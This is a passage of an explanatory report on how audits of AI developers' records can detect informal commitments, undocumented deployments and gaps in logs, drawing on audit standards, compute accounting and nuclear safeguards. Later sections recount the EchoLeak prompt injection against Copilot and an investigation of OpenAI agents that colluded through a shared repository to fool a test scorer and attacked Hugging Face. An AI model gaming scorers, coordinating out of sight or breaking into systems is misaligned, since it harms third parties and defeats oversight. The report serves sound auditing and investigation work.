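# How far audits of AI developers' documents capture informal commitments and undocumented deployments

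## What does an audit based on a developer's documents examine?

AI developers are companies that train and deploy their own advanced AI models. Their work produces written records, including software logs of which account used which model, engineers' change requests, committee minutes, and the safety rules that policy staff write for publication. A documentation-based audit is a review that relies mainly on these records as evidence. The auditor compares what the company promised with what its own files show.

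Demand for such audits grew after the AI Seoul Summit of 2024, where companies agreed to publish frontier safety frameworks, which set out how a company identifies catastrophic risks from its models, such as help with biological weapons, and what it will do about them. Twelve companies had published one by 2025. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) recount in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* that signatories of the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI must supply their frameworks to the EU AI Office. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework that also covers internal deployment, meaning the use of an AI system only within the company that built it. A company that violates its own framework risks a fine of up to $1 million per violation. Someone therefore has to check whether companies follow their frameworks. Records can answer part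 of that question, but they are less helpful when a manager made a promise in conversation, staff used a model that nobody had formally released, or someone waived a rule.

An audit of a developer's documents examines what the company did with a model and who authorized it, whereas a test gives the model tasks and scores its answers. *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), published by the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, covers both kinds of work in describing three ways for an outsider to confirm a developer's own safety work. In replication testing, the outsider reruns the developer's evaluations. In a methodology review, the outsider reads the test designs and judges whether they measure the right thing. In a holistic review, the outsider traces the argument from the test results to the conclusion that the model is safe. Methodology and holistic reviews are mostly reading,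 and the Forum concedes that a methodology review cannot catch errors that appear only when the tests run. Testing, in turn, would not reveal that staff had used a model for three months without the approval that company policy requires.

### The records and what each can prove

Software writes access and inference logs automatically. Access logs record when a person or program opens a protected resource, such as the model's weights (the learned numbers that make up the model), and inference logs record when a model answers a request. Companies keep both for security, billing and abuse detection. The logs can prove that a certain account called a certain model version at a certain time, but they seldom show who authorised the use or why. An auditor also cannot assume that every use was logged. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, lists detailed logging among the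 company's protections for unreleased weights, but for interface access to unreleased model parameters it states only that provisioning "may be monitored and logged".

Training and compute logs come from the software that schedules work on the company's chips and from the training program itself. Engineers need them to find faults and share out computing time. The logs can prove that a training run of a certain size took place and produced a checkpoint, a saved copy of the model, even if the company never announced one. They don't record what staff later did with the checkpoint. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets a goal of gathering logs of all critical AI development in one place and having AI search them for trouble, including concerning behaviour by insiders. Where developers keep such logs in separate systems, an auditor has to know which logs to ask for.

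A ticket is an entry in a work-tracking system that requests, approves or records a change. An engineer or product manager opens one because colleagues will not act without it. If the change went through the system, the ticket can prove who asked for it, who agreed and when. Approval minutes serve a similar purpose for decisions made at a more senior level. A committee's secretary writes them so that the decision will be recognized as valid later. They prove that the committee met and decided, but they may leave out the objections and spoken conditions that preceded the vote.

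Release records document a model's launch. They include approvals, version entries and system cards, which are public accounts of a model's tests and risks. Product, safety and legal staff write these records for customers and regulators. The records prove that the company acknowledged a launch and show what it chose to report about it.

Safety policies show what a company had promised on a given date. Anthropic put five versions of its policy into force between 24 February and 8 July 2026, so a reviewer covering that year must compare each decision with the version then in force. Incident reports show that the company knew of an event. The staff who respond to an incident write them, partly to learn from it and partly because laws require notice of some incidents. OpenAI may learn of a possible incident from automated monitoring, an employee, a user or the press, and staff then assess whether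 it qualifies as an AI safety incident. An event that nobody noticed, or that staff judged too minor, may never get a full report.

### One release, from request to launch

Suppose a developer wants to launch a model and follows the steps OpenAI has published. A research team finishes training, and the compute log records the job and the checkpoint. A product manager opens a ticket naming the checkpoint and requests its release to paying customers. Evaluators test the model and report on its capabilities, and a separate report describes the safeguards. Both reports are part of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), its policy on capabilities that could cause severe harm. According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews both reports, judges the remaining risk and recommends to leadership whether to deploy.

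Minutes or an approval email record leadership's decision. Under the 2026 framework, OpenAI also documents why it considers the remaining risk acceptable and under what foreseeable conditions that reasoning might fail. Safety staff publish the system card. An engineer then routes customer traffic to the new version and closes the ticket. The first customer request appears in the inference log.

An auditor who has the developer's records can check them against each other. The checkpoint in the evaluation report should be the same one that serves customers, which it would not be if the developer trained the model further after the evaluation. The approval should be dated before the first customer request. However, Stelling and colleagues quote an OpenAI provision that lets leadership decide without the Safety Advisory Group's participation. If the auditor found a decision with no recommendation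 behind it, they would have to work out whether someone had used this provision or skipped a step.

### What may never enter the trail

An informal commitment is a promise or understanding that people state aloud, imply or leave in messages but never put into a contract or policy. For example, the head of research might assure the safety team over lunch that the new model will not power coding agents until the red team, the staff who attack a model to find its weaknesses, has finished. Nobody fills in a form to make such a promise, so no system records it. If the head of research forgets it, the ticket for the coding agent will still look in order.

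An undocumented deployment is a model in use, inside or outside the company, with no matching entry in the records an auditor receives. For example, a research group might put an unreleased checkpoint behind the company's internal chat tool. If the release procedure starts only at an external launch, the model gets no ticket or system card. The inference log may show its traffic, perhaps under a code name that is not on the auditor's list of models. Published policies can allow such gaps. The processes in OpenAI's 2026 framework apply to models deployed externally, and only "in some cases" to internal ones. Anthropic's Risk Reports, published every three to six months, cover an internal model only if the company uses it for large-scale, fully autonomous research or has determined that certain of its risks significantly exceed those of models already covered.

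An exemption is a decision that a rule, review or monitoring requirement does not apply to a given model, team, customer or activity. Some exemptions are official, such as Anthropic's exemptions for trusted users from the classifiers that screen for dangerous requests. Others are one person's judgement, as when an engineer decides that a lightly retrained model counts as the old one and needs no new evaluation. A check that nobody ran leaves no record, so the auditor cannot tell whether someone waived it, forgot it or rightly thought it did not apply.

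A rule's scope can have the same effect without anyone making a decision. According to the forum post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, the company's rules for models with high cyber capability probably require safeguards against misaligned behaviour (a model acting against its developer's intentions) for large-scale internal deployment. On that reading, a small internal trial would need no waiver.

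### Kinds of review

The cheapest reviews use only public documents. The *OpenAI Transparency Report* from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM) scores OpenAI on a series of indicators. OpenAI earns a point for naming its web crawler and explaining how site owners can opt out, while other entries read "Not disclosed". Anyone can repeat this kind of scoring, but it measures what a developer discloses and cannot confirm what the developer does.

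A compliance review checks whether a company followed its own safety framework. In *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks*, Homewood, Williams and colleagues (2025) distinguish this from an adequacy review, which assesses whether the framework and the way the company applies it are good enough to contain the risks. A company with a weak framework can therefore pass a compliance review. Homewood and colleagues prefer "review" to "audit" because audits typically test compliance with legal duties, follow a more formal procedure and give a higher level of assurance.

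Either exercise may draw on non-public records, and here access varies enormously, from reading one confidential report to an embedded assessment with access like an employee's. Homewood and colleagues list 24 sources of evidence in four tiers:

- Structural sources show how the company means to govern itself. They include organisation charts, board minutes and written representations, which are signed statements by management.
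- Procedural sources show how it puts those intentions into practice: process documents, internal reports, request tickets, approval emails.
- Operational sources show daily work, through staff interviews, message threads, attendance at meetings and walkthroughs in which the reviewer follows a task from start to finish.
- Technical sources include evaluation results, monitoring tools, system logs and the reviewer's own tests.

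They then sketch three levels of ambition for each of six design questions.

| Question | Minimalist | More ambitious | Comprehensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who reviews? | A Big Four accounting firm | A Big Four firm with a firm that evaluates AI models | A Big Four firm with experts from several fields |
| Which evidence? | Structural | Structural and procedural, plus staff interviews | All four tiers |
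| Against what yardstick? | The framework as written | A light set of controls | A detailed set of controls |
| What do outsiders learn? | That a review took place | The overall result; key stakeholders get a summary | A summary; key stakeholders get detailed results |
| What follows from a failure? | No delay to any action | Some actions wait until a few key areas comply | Some actions wait until key areas comply |
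| When? | Ad hoc | Every 12 months | Every 12 months |

A control is a policy, process or technical measure that modifies risk. The reviewer tests a random selection of controls and notes deviations. For example, to test whether a safety case (the written argument that a model is safe enough) stays accurate after launch, the reviewer might check whether two named people monitor it and whether someone reviews the threats each quarter. Because the controls derive from the framework's written commitments, a promise made only in conversation has no control to test, so the audit will miss it.

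The paper's list places system logs in the technical tier, although its text also mentions logs among the procedural sources. If reviewers follow the list, those at the middle level read tickets and minutes but not the logs that could contradict them. Homewood and colleagues consider only the minimalist and middle levels feasible for a leading company's first review, and they allow companies to withhold sources they find particularly sensitive or costly.

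The paper acknowledges that reviewers who use only procedural sources miss culture, tacit knowledge and undocumented norms, and that staff who expect an outsider to read their messages may censor themselves or move to channels that leave no trace. Interviews and walkthroughs reveal some of this. How much is a matter of judgement for now, because the paper bases its argument on finance, nuclear power and other industries, not on completed reviews of AI developers.

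### What companies promise about audits

In a December 2025 study, Stelling and colleagues scored the twelve published frameworks on 65 criteria, using only the public text. Overall scores ranged from 8% to 34%, with a median of 18%. Seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Amazon, scored zero on internal audit. Microsoft had the highest internal audit score, 50%, because it placed its framework under the company's independent internal audit, though it was unclear from the text whether those auditors would examine AI risks or only procedure.

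Promises of external audit were more common. G42, an Abu Dhabi company, scored 90% for promising annual external audits of compliance with its framework. The study discloses that SaferAI, its authors' organisation, helped write that framework. Anthropic scored 75% for promising a roughly annual third-party compliance review. OpenAI scored 50% for promising outside checks of security controls and safeguards, but not an audit of adherence to the framework as a whole. None of the twelve companies promised not to interfere with outside evaluators' findings.

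These scores rate what companies promise, so a company that doesn't keep its promises may score too high. Stelling and colleagues note that xAI released its model Grok 4 without a model card, a document similar to a system card, despite a commitment to share evaluation results. A company with sound practices but sparse documents may also score too low. The researchers write that outsiders cannot tell these cases apart without independent audits.

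The scores also describe the texts of 2025, and both leaders have since changed theirs. When OpenAI (2026) added the Frontier Governance Framework, it stated that its Preparedness Framework remains the foundation of its approach. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) shows the company still measuring models against the Preparedness Framework. The added document improves somewhat on the zero for internal audit, because OpenAI now commits to ongoing legal and compliance reviews of whether its risk management follows the framework, and to a yearly assessment of the framework itself. It does not name an audit function independent of the people who manage the risk. Its provisions for external audit have changed little, since the company "may" consult outside experts and the outside audits it names concern security.

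Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026. The version in force from July keeps the roughly annual third-party review and still limits it to procedure, a restriction the study criticised. It adds outside review of Risk Reports, which Anthropic must commission when a report covers highly capable models and the public version omits information that matters for judging the risk. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body separate from the board, can also require such a review and, according to Anthropic's change log, has had the power to approve the reviewers since April. Reviewers may publish anything except confidential material, including complaints about how Anthropic treated them, so the study's finding on that point no longer holds for Anthropic.

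These reviewers receive the Risk Report with minimal redactions and some answers to follow-up questions. The company wrote the report for readers, and the reviewers do not receive the tickets and logs behind it. Anthropic's two-sentence commitment to a compliance review does not specify which records the reviewer will see.

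## How can an auditor test whether the records are complete?

An auditor who obtains every ticket a developer holds still has to find out whether some deployments never got one. Suppose the work-tracking system contains 400 release tickets for the year, and the auditor draws 60 at random and finds a proper approval behind each. That is good evidence about the 400, but not about a model that a team put into service without opening a ticket, because that model could not appear in the sample or even in a review of all 400 tickets.

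Financial auditors have the same difficulty with unrecorded debts and sales. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which sets standards for auditors of companies listed in the United States, separates two risks in its sampling standard, *AS 2315*. Sampling risk is the chance that a sample differs from the whole, and it shrinks as the sample grows. Nonsampling risk covers everything else that can mislead an auditor, including a procedure that cannot answer the question. An example in the standard is confirming the customer debts in a company's books, which will not reveal debts that the company left out. Searching release tickets for models without tickets is the same kind of mistake, and a larger sample does not correct it.

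### Existence tests and completeness tests

Auditors use the term "assertions" for the claims managers make about the accounts they publish. In *AS 1105*, the PCAOB's standard on evidence, "existence or occurrence" is the claim that recorded assets are real and recorded transactions took place, and "completeness" is the claim that the accounts include everything they should. To test existence, an auditor picks an entry in the records and checks that it is real and that someone properly authorised it. To test completeness, the auditor picks an item from a source outside the records and looks for its entry in them.

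The international standard on evidence, ISA 500, calls this the direction of testing. XRB's *ISA (NZ) 500 Audit Evidence* (2011), the New Zealand text that conforms to it, uses a company's unpaid bills as an example. An auditor who suspects that the company has overstated its debts can test the recorded bills. If the auditor suspects understatement, the recorded bills are irrelevant, and the auditor looks instead at payments made after the end of the year, suppliers' statements and delivery reports with no matching invoice. Similarly, the PCAOB suggests sampling shipping documents to find unrecorded sales.

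IAASB, the international board that writes ISA 500, is revising the standard. Its *Proposed Revisions for Audit Evidence & Risk Response* (2026) would strengthen the requirements for judging whether information is relevant and reliable, and is open for comment until 15 December 2026. None of these standards binds reviewers of an AI developer's safety practices, so a reviewer has to negotiate the access needed to test completeness.

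Proposals for auditing AI developers include both kinds of test, though existence tests are more natural to propose. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) suggests comparing deployment decisions with the thresholds in the company's framework and checking whether any deployment went ahead despite documented safety concerns. Both tests could expose serious failures, but they start from a decision or concern that somebody wrote down. The paper also lists logs of access and infrastructure activity as evidence, which could give an auditor a starting point outside the approval records.

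### A completeness test at an AI developer

An auditor can check the release register, the company's list of models approved for use, against other records of running models. Most running models have an endpoint, an address to which other software sends requests, and at many companies those requests pass through a gateway, a server that checks and forwards them. A running model also uses chips, costs money and needs an account with permission to load its weights. Different teams usually keep the data on requests, chips, spending and permissions for their own purposes, so a model that someone forgets to register will probably still appear in at least one of these sources.

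| Source | What the auditor lists from it | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Gateway traffic | Every endpoint that answered a request | Models that staff call directly |
| Compute scheduler | Long-running jobs that serve a model | Machines outside the scheduler; small models inside another job |
| Billing | Internal charges and cloud invoices for running models | Use that a team charges to a general research budget |
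| Credentials | Accounts and keys that can load weights or call a model | Use through a shared account |

Before matching records, the auditor has to define what counts as one deployment. A workable unit is one version of a model serving one group of users through one route. A model may serve ten endpoints, and an endpoint may switch to a new model. If the register lists models and the gateway lists endpoint addresses, a simple comparison will produce many false alarms.

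Auditors can match models more reliably by a digest of the weights file than by name, since engineers often use code names. A digest is a short string that a program calculates from the file's contents, and it changes if anyone alters the file. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) also proposes statistical signatures of models, which auditors could use to confirm that the models they examined are the ones in deployment.

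Suppose the auditor finds traffic to an endpoint called heron-2, which is not on the register. Scheduler records show that a job has held 16 chips for it since 3 March. The account that started the job belongs to a research group, and the digest matches a checkpoint that the company had approved for testing only. The group's manager says heron-2 is a test. The auditor then checks who sent the requests. If they came from an evaluation program, the manager is probably right, but if 300 employees used the model to write code, the company had an internal deployment missing from its register.

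Under the PCAOB's evidence standard, asking company staff is not sufficient by itself to show that a control works, so a manager's word would not be enough. Under its sampling standard, an auditor who cannot examine a selected item should ordinarily count it as a deviation. At an AI developer, an endpoint whose logs have expired would therefore count as unmatched until someone produces other evidence.

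The auditor should also ask why the entry is missing. The group may have forgotten to register heron-2, the rules may never have required it to, or someone may have kept the model off the register on purpose. If the omission was deliberate, other records from the same people deserve less trust, so a single unmatched endpoint can matter more than the overall rate.

### What a clean sample proves

If both lists use the same identifiers, a computer can match every endpoint to the register, so the auditor has no reason to sample. The PCAOB's evidence standard mentions automation as one situation in which an auditor might test every item. Sampling becomes necessary when a person must check each match, for instance by reading the approval and comparing its conditions with how people used the model.

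Suppose a share p of the deployments in the gateway's list has no entry in the register. If the auditor picks one at random, the chance that it matches is 1 − p. The chance that n independent picks all match is (1 − p)^n. To find the largest p that is still reasonably compatible with a clean result, set this chance to 5% and solve:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

If an auditor checks 100 deployments and finds them all in the register, the auditor can say with 95% confidence that at most 2.95% of the deployments on the list are unregistered. This upper bound is 9.5% if the auditor checks 30 deployments and finds them all, and 1% for 300. For 60 it is 4.9%, which agrees with an example in the PCAOB's sampling standard, where 60 items without a deviation support a tolerable rate of 5%. If one of the 100 deployments is missing from the register, the bound rises from 2.95% to 4.7%.

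The bound applies only to deployments that the outside source could have recorded. Let c be the share of all deployments that pass through the gateway, and u the sample's upper bound on the unregistered share of those deployments. If every deployment that avoids the gateway is unregistered, the overall unregistered share could be as high as (1 − c) + c × u. For example, if the gateway carries 80% of deployments and all 100 sampled deployments are in the register, u is about 3% and the overall unregistered share could be as high as about 22%. The auditor cannot learn c from the gateway, however large the sample.

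To find undocumented deployments, the auditor should first reduce the traffic to a list of distinct endpoints and then sample from that list. Sampling individual requests would nearly always miss small internal trials, which are the deployments most likely to lack a release record. A model that receives one request in every 100,000 has about a 0.1% chance of appearing in a sample of 100 requests.

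### Estimating what neither list shows

An auditor with two lists of deployments can try to estimate how many are missing from both. Biologists use the same technique, capture-recapture, to estimate fish populations. They catch and mark some fish, release them, and later check what fraction of a second catch is marked.

Suppose a developer has 60 deployments on its register and 50 in its gateway logs, with 40 in both. The auditor knows of 60 + 50 − 40 = 70 deployments. Ten of these appear in the logs but not on the register. The logs contain 40 of the 60 registered deployments, or two thirds. If they also contain two thirds of all deployments, then the 50 in the logs are two thirds of the total, and the total is

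60 × 50 / 40 = 75.

By this estimate, 15 deployments are unregistered, including five that appear in neither list. A standard uncertainty formula gives a 95% range of roughly 70 to 81 for the total number of deployments.

That range is misleadingly narrow, because the calculation assumes that a deployment's absence from the register has no bearing on its chance of appearing in the logs. Off-record use tends to break this assumption. A researcher who skips the register to save time may also call the model directly and skip the gateway, and someone who is hiding a model will avoid both. The ten unregistered deployments in the logs are then a smaller fraction of the unregistered total than the calculation supposes. If the logs contain a share b of the unregistered deployments, the unregistered total is 10 / b. The observed counts stay the same whatever b is, but the answer changes a great deal:

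| Share of unregistered deployments in the gateway logs | Unregistered deployments | All deployments |
|---|---|---|
| Two thirds, as the estimate assumes | 15 | 75 |
| One half | 20 | 80 |
| One third | 30 | 90 |
| One tenth | 100 | 160 |

An auditor cannot tell from the two lists which row is true. A third list, such as billing records, can help if it contains deployments that the first two lack, because the auditor can then check whether deployments missing from one list tend to be missing from another. It does not help with deployments missing from all three.

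The estimate can also be too high. Some approved models process files overnight without using the gateway, while most experimental models may go through it because that is the easiest way to share them. The logs would then contain a larger share of the unregistered deployments than of the registered ones. Failed matches also raise the estimate. If code names hid five of the 40 true matches, the auditor would count 35, and the estimate would rise to 86.

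The estimate of 75 is therefore weak evidence that five deployments are missing. The ten unregistered deployments are a much firmer finding because the auditor can name each one and ask about it. If off-record use does tend to avoid both lists, and the matching is sound, 75 is a rough minimum for the total number of deployments.

### Checking an extract that the company prepared

An auditor will rarely get to search a developer's systems freely. More often, an engineer runs a query and sends the auditor a file. A query limited to "production" systems would leave out every research endpoint, and the engineer might have written it that way in good faith. Every count and bound above would then apply only to the records in the file.

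The PCAOB's evidence standard requires auditors to test the accuracy and completeness of information a company produces, or to test the company's controls over it. The XRB text explains that completeness matters because a test of whether payments were authorised is less reliable when some payments are missing from the set. Guidance from the Center for Audit Quality, a body for US public company auditors, adds that when a control relies on a system-generated report, the auditor has to test both the control and the controls over the report (CAQ, 2019). For example, a safety manager who diligently reviews a monthly list of new endpoints can still miss some because the list omits them.

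For an extract from gateway logs, the auditor can ask for the text of the query, read its filters and watch an engineer run it. The number of requests in the file should match a total from another source, such as the company's billing count. The auditor can also pick entries in the live system and look for them in the file, or send a few requests to different endpoints at noted times, without telling whoever prepares the extract, and check whether they appear. Sending requests tests the logging as well as the query, but only at endpoints the auditor already knows about.

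Companies delete logs, so the timing of an auditor's request matters. The XRB text says that some electronic information may not be retrievable after a certain period, and that an auditor may need to ask the company to keep it. A developer that stores gateway logs for 30 days cannot supply them for a deployment that ended months earlier, unless the auditor asked for them to be kept before they were deleted.

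A developer could alter a cloud company's invoice before passing it to an auditor. When the audited company supplies outside documents like this, the PCAOB requires the auditor to find out where the information came from and how the company handled it, and then to test for changes or test the controls against them. The PCAOB also treats evidence that the auditor obtains directly as generally more reliable, so a bill sent straight from the cloud company would be better than a copy from the developer's finance team.

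Some developers may offer cryptographic protection of their logs instead. In a hash chain, each entry includes a digest of the one before, so anyone who later alters an entry breaks the chain. The chain doesn't reveal events that were never logged. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) describes an experiment from another preprint, in which researchers introduced 28 omissions and fabrications into a log that an AI agent's own software kept about itself. The hash chain flagged none of them, while a log kept outside that software flagged all 28. The experiment is small and concerns agents' actions, but the same reasoning applies to a release register.

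*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes designing AI systems so that every external action passes through a point that records the action before carrying it out. At a developer, the equivalent would be a gateway that forwards requests only to models that have a register entry. The auditor would then have to check that no other route to the models exists, which would be hard in a research company where many engineers can start a job and load weights.

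*Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) calls an audit built on self-reported logs "a narrative, not evidence". It calculates that an internal audit using the provider's logs and the audited party's own family of models would find nothing in the worst case. That result comes from a theoretical model and is too harsh a description of company logs in general. In the heron-2 example, the developer's own logs exposed the gap in its register. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* gives a more accurate account, in which one authenticated action can prove a violation if the record of what was permitted is complete. To show that no violation occurred, an auditor needs independent records that would have revealed one.

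### Accounting for all the computing power

An auditor can also test completeness by comparing the records with a known total. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes how a developer might prove that it had not trained a model above a certain size. The developer would provide verification of every workload in its data centres and show that together they add up to the centres' full capacity. Researchers call this compute accounting. In the version described in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), the operator tries to show that the unverified chip operations are too few for a violation.

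Compute accounting is much better at ruling out a large secret training run than a small undocumented deployment. For example, a developer with 10,000 chips has 7.2 million chip-hours available in a 30-day month. If verified jobs account for 6.9 million, and idle time and repairs for another 200,000, then 100,000 chip-hours remain, or 1.4%. A training run that needs a million chip-hours could not fit in that remainder. However, a model that runs on eight chips all month uses only 5,760 chip-hours, so 17 such models could fit.

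The remainder is also hard to measure. Chips often repeat operations during training to save memory, and *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* notes that a developer could exploit the resulting gap between the work a job requires and the work the chips perform. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) considers estimates from sensors outside the chips, which would reduce reliance on the developer's figures. One of its options assumes that the declared jobs ran efficiently, so an honest developer's inefficient jobs would look like unexplained computing.

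Brundage and colleagues set out four levels of assurance for audits of AI developers. At the second level, auditors spend months with a company, interview its staff and see samples of its logs and compute allocation records, but the paper lists undisclosed training runs and "shadow" systems among the things such an audit cannot detect. The third level could find large undisclosed training runs if compute accounting were good enough, and only the fourth could find relatively small hidden jobs. In January 2026 they judged the third level at least very difficult to achieve and the fourth infeasible. They recommend the second level as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers, but an audit at that level could still miss a hidden internal model.

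### How nuclear inspectors came to look for undeclared activity

Nuclear safeguards changed in a similar way. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states do not divert nuclear material from peaceful uses to weapons. Until the early 1990s, its inspectors worked mainly from each state's declarations. They measured the material at declared sites and compared the result with the state's books. Any difference was "material unaccounted for", like the unexplained chip-hours above.

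After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors discovered that Iraq had been running a secret enrichment programme. Some of the work had taken place at Tuwaitha, a site that inspectors had visited regularly to check declared material. Those checks did not reveal the programme because they tested whether the declared material was still where it should be.

The agency then gave more weight to whether a state's declarations were complete. In 1997 its board approved the Model Additional Protocol, which states can adopt in addition to their existing agreements. States that adopt it must declare more of their nuclear industry, including the manufacture of certain equipment, and must give inspectors access to more places. Inspectors also wipe surfaces to check for traces of nuclear material and study satellite images. In audit terms, the agency had mostly tested for existence, and it added tests for completeness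 while continuing to measure declared material.

AI auditors have less to work with than IAEA inspectors. Uranium enrichment can leave particles in a building long after it stops, whereas a model that has been shut down may leave only the logs the company chose to keep. IAEA inspectors can also rely on rights of access that a state has accepted by treaty. Brundage and colleagues borrow from arms control for their fourth level, which would include short-notice inspections of facilities and rewards for whistleblowers who disclose unaccounted-for computing.

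### Events that leave no trace

A completeness test can find a missing entry only if the event left evidence outside the register. If an engineer copies a small model to a personal laptop over an unmonitored connection and runs it there, the gateway logs no requests, the scheduler lists no job and the company receives no bill. Spoken promises and waivers leave no trace in these systems either. An auditor could match every running endpoint to an approved release and still miss the laptop copy, the promises and the waivers.

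## How well do logs show what AI systems did?

An auditor who matches every running model to a release record knows that the company acknowledged each model, but not what it did. This matters most for AI agents, which carry out tasks by running commands and using other software, sometimes for days without supervision. The main record of an agent's work is its transcript, which stores its reasoning, commands and outputs during one run.

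A transcript is far more detailed than a ticket, and software records it automatically. Even so, in the summer of 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each had transcripts of their agents breaking into other organisations' systems and did not at first know it. The investigations that followed give a good idea of what can be learned from such logs.

### What an agent's log has to contain

In *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) worked out which records an investigator would need to tell apart the possible causes of an incident. The cause may be a flaw in how the company built the agent, such as faulty training data; something in the agent's environment, such as a web page with hidden instructions; or a mistake the agent made during the task, such as overlooking an error message.

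The paper's example is EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft's office assistant, Copilot. An attacker could send an email with hidden instructions that made Copilot disclose private information. Outsiders cannot tell from the public advisories whether Copilot mistook the attacker's instructions for the user's or recognised them as malicious and complied anyway. The model's written reasoning might settle this, but according to the paper, such reasoning does not always match the process behind a model's actions.

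| Record | What an investigator can learn from it |
|---|---|
| Prompts, and outside material such as web pages | Who or what prompted the action |
| Reasoning, commands and outputs | What the agent did and the reasons it gave |
| Timestamps and identifiers | The order of events, and which agent and model version acted |
| Change logs for each model version | Whether a recent update introduced the fault |
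| Tool records, including whose credentials the agent used | What the agent reached, and with whose permission |
| Settings such as the random seed | How to run the incident again |

The agent's other software needs logs too, because a filter or a program that passes on tool results can cause an incident by itself. Even a full activity log misses some facts. For example, if an agent's log consists of browser screenshots, an investigator may not be able to tell whether someone accepted a website's data policy in an earlier session.

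Ezell and colleagues recommend that developers keep complete logs for an initial period, extend it if an investigation begins, and keep logs longer for riskier work, such as financial decisions. When they wrote in 2025, Anthropic stored inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years if it detected a violation of its usage policies. Anthropic and OpenAI also let approved customers opt out of storage altogether, which would leave investigators with few logs to examine.

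### The investigation at OpenAI

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing agents on ExploitGym, a set of hacking exercises in which each agent must break into a target program through a specified weakness. OpenAI meant each agent to work alone. But many had been given impossible tasks by mistake and began looking for ways to cheat. About 1,200 agents found they could leave messages for one another in a shared software repository. By 13 July they had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of the agents had joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets.

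OpenAI's systems were storing the agents' transcripts, but the company took at least a week after the first misbehaviour to realise that its own models were responsible, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. By then, Hugging Face had already contacted the FBI. Hugging Face's own forensic analysis counted about 17,600 automated actions over two and a half days.

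OpenAI then let three outside investigators work at its offices for six days, spread over three visits. They describe the work in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI systems, and Ryan Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They took no payment, but they used free access to OpenAI's models that they valued at about $400,000.

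They agreed seven questions with the company:

1. Which models took part, and had OpenAI deployed them internally or only tested them?
2. What instructions did the agents have?
3. What did the agents do, and in what order?
4. How did they reason about it?
5. Did they try to conceal their actions?
6. Did they collaborate?
7. Did the ExploitGym exercise contribute to the misbehaviour?

OpenAI requested the last question and set the period under review, 26 June to 13 July. The agreement excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security breach and the quality of the company's investigation. It also excluded the message boards that agents had used during training since May, and a compromise of OpenAI's infrastructure that continued after 13 July. The investigators could therefore report much about the agents but little about the people responsible for monitoring them.

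The investigators' evidence eventually consisted of about 1,300 transcripts, 1.2 million entries from the message board and conversations with nine OpenAI researchers. Most of the entries were fragments of files, so the entries amount to only about 70,000 messages and files. The investigators could not search OpenAI's infrastructure themselves and had to ask for each dataset. They also could not run the main model in the incident, an unreleased one that accounted for about 95% of the agents. OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted the model, and that its own researchers could not use it either.

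METR had asked for more in July. The Decoder reports that METR wanted investigators to be able to run every model involved, reproduce the behaviour and search the training data for similar incidents. The investigation at OpenAI did not cover how the behaviour arose in training or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. Transcripts of a single episode would be weak evidence on either question.

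### From 80 transcripts to 1,300

On their first visit, at the end of July, the investigators started with about 80 transcripts that OpenAI had selected and a partial reconstruction of the message board. They asked for more, and OpenAI added about 200 transcripts and all the board entries, which arrived late on the last day. OpenAI had found these transcripts, about 285 in all, by searching for signs of intrusion, such as mentions of Hugging Face's internal systems.

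Such a search is a sensible way to find attackers quickly but a poor way to count the agents that took part, because it may miss an agent that used different words or helped the attackers without interacting with Hugging Face. In their first draft, Wijk and colleagues wrote that they could not draw confident conclusions, partly because they did not know how complete the data were. On 3 August they sent OpenAI a proposal for broader datasets. They were willing to continue without them if the report could describe the gaps, and OpenAI chose that option because assembling all the data would take substantial time.

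On the second visit they measured how much agent activity was missing from the transcripts. They drew 100 messages at random from the board, found that 15 concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and searched the 285 transcripts for the agents that wrote those 15. They found three. OpenAI searched more thoroughly and found six, then repeated the exercise with about 300 messages that were clearly about the attack and traced a quarter of them. The company estimated that the dataset contained roughly 30% of agent activity.

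It then invited the investigators back and gave them 1,196 transcripts, some of which they already had. This time the set consisted of every ExploitGym transcript from the two models, dated 7 to 13 July, that contained the message board's address.

The additional transcripts changed the investigators' understanding of who was coordinating the agents. Many messages contained the word PHASEONE, which they had taken for a stage in one of the agents' projects. On the third visit they learned that PHASEONE was an agent that had organised much of the work. Someone who stopped after the first visit would have misunderstood PHASEONE's role despite having genuine records.

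The investigators also used the transcripts to infer the agents' motive, which Hugging Face could not have learned by counting actions on its own servers. Before the investigation, The Decoder reported that the agents' goal was to steal test solutions. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how ExploitGym's automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. An AI-assisted analysis of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour classified about 60% as mainly interested in the scorer and about 30% as seeking solutions or other agents' transcripts. The investigators did not have time to check these classifications carefully, and they found the two motives hard to separate.

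### How the investigators tested for completeness

The message board was a source outside the transcripts, so the investigators could run a completeness test much like an auditor's search for unrecorded debts. If the transcripts were complete, every message on the board should have an author among them. On the third visit they proceeded as follows:

1. They drew 100 messages at random from those that agents had posted between 7 and 13 July, leaving out files.
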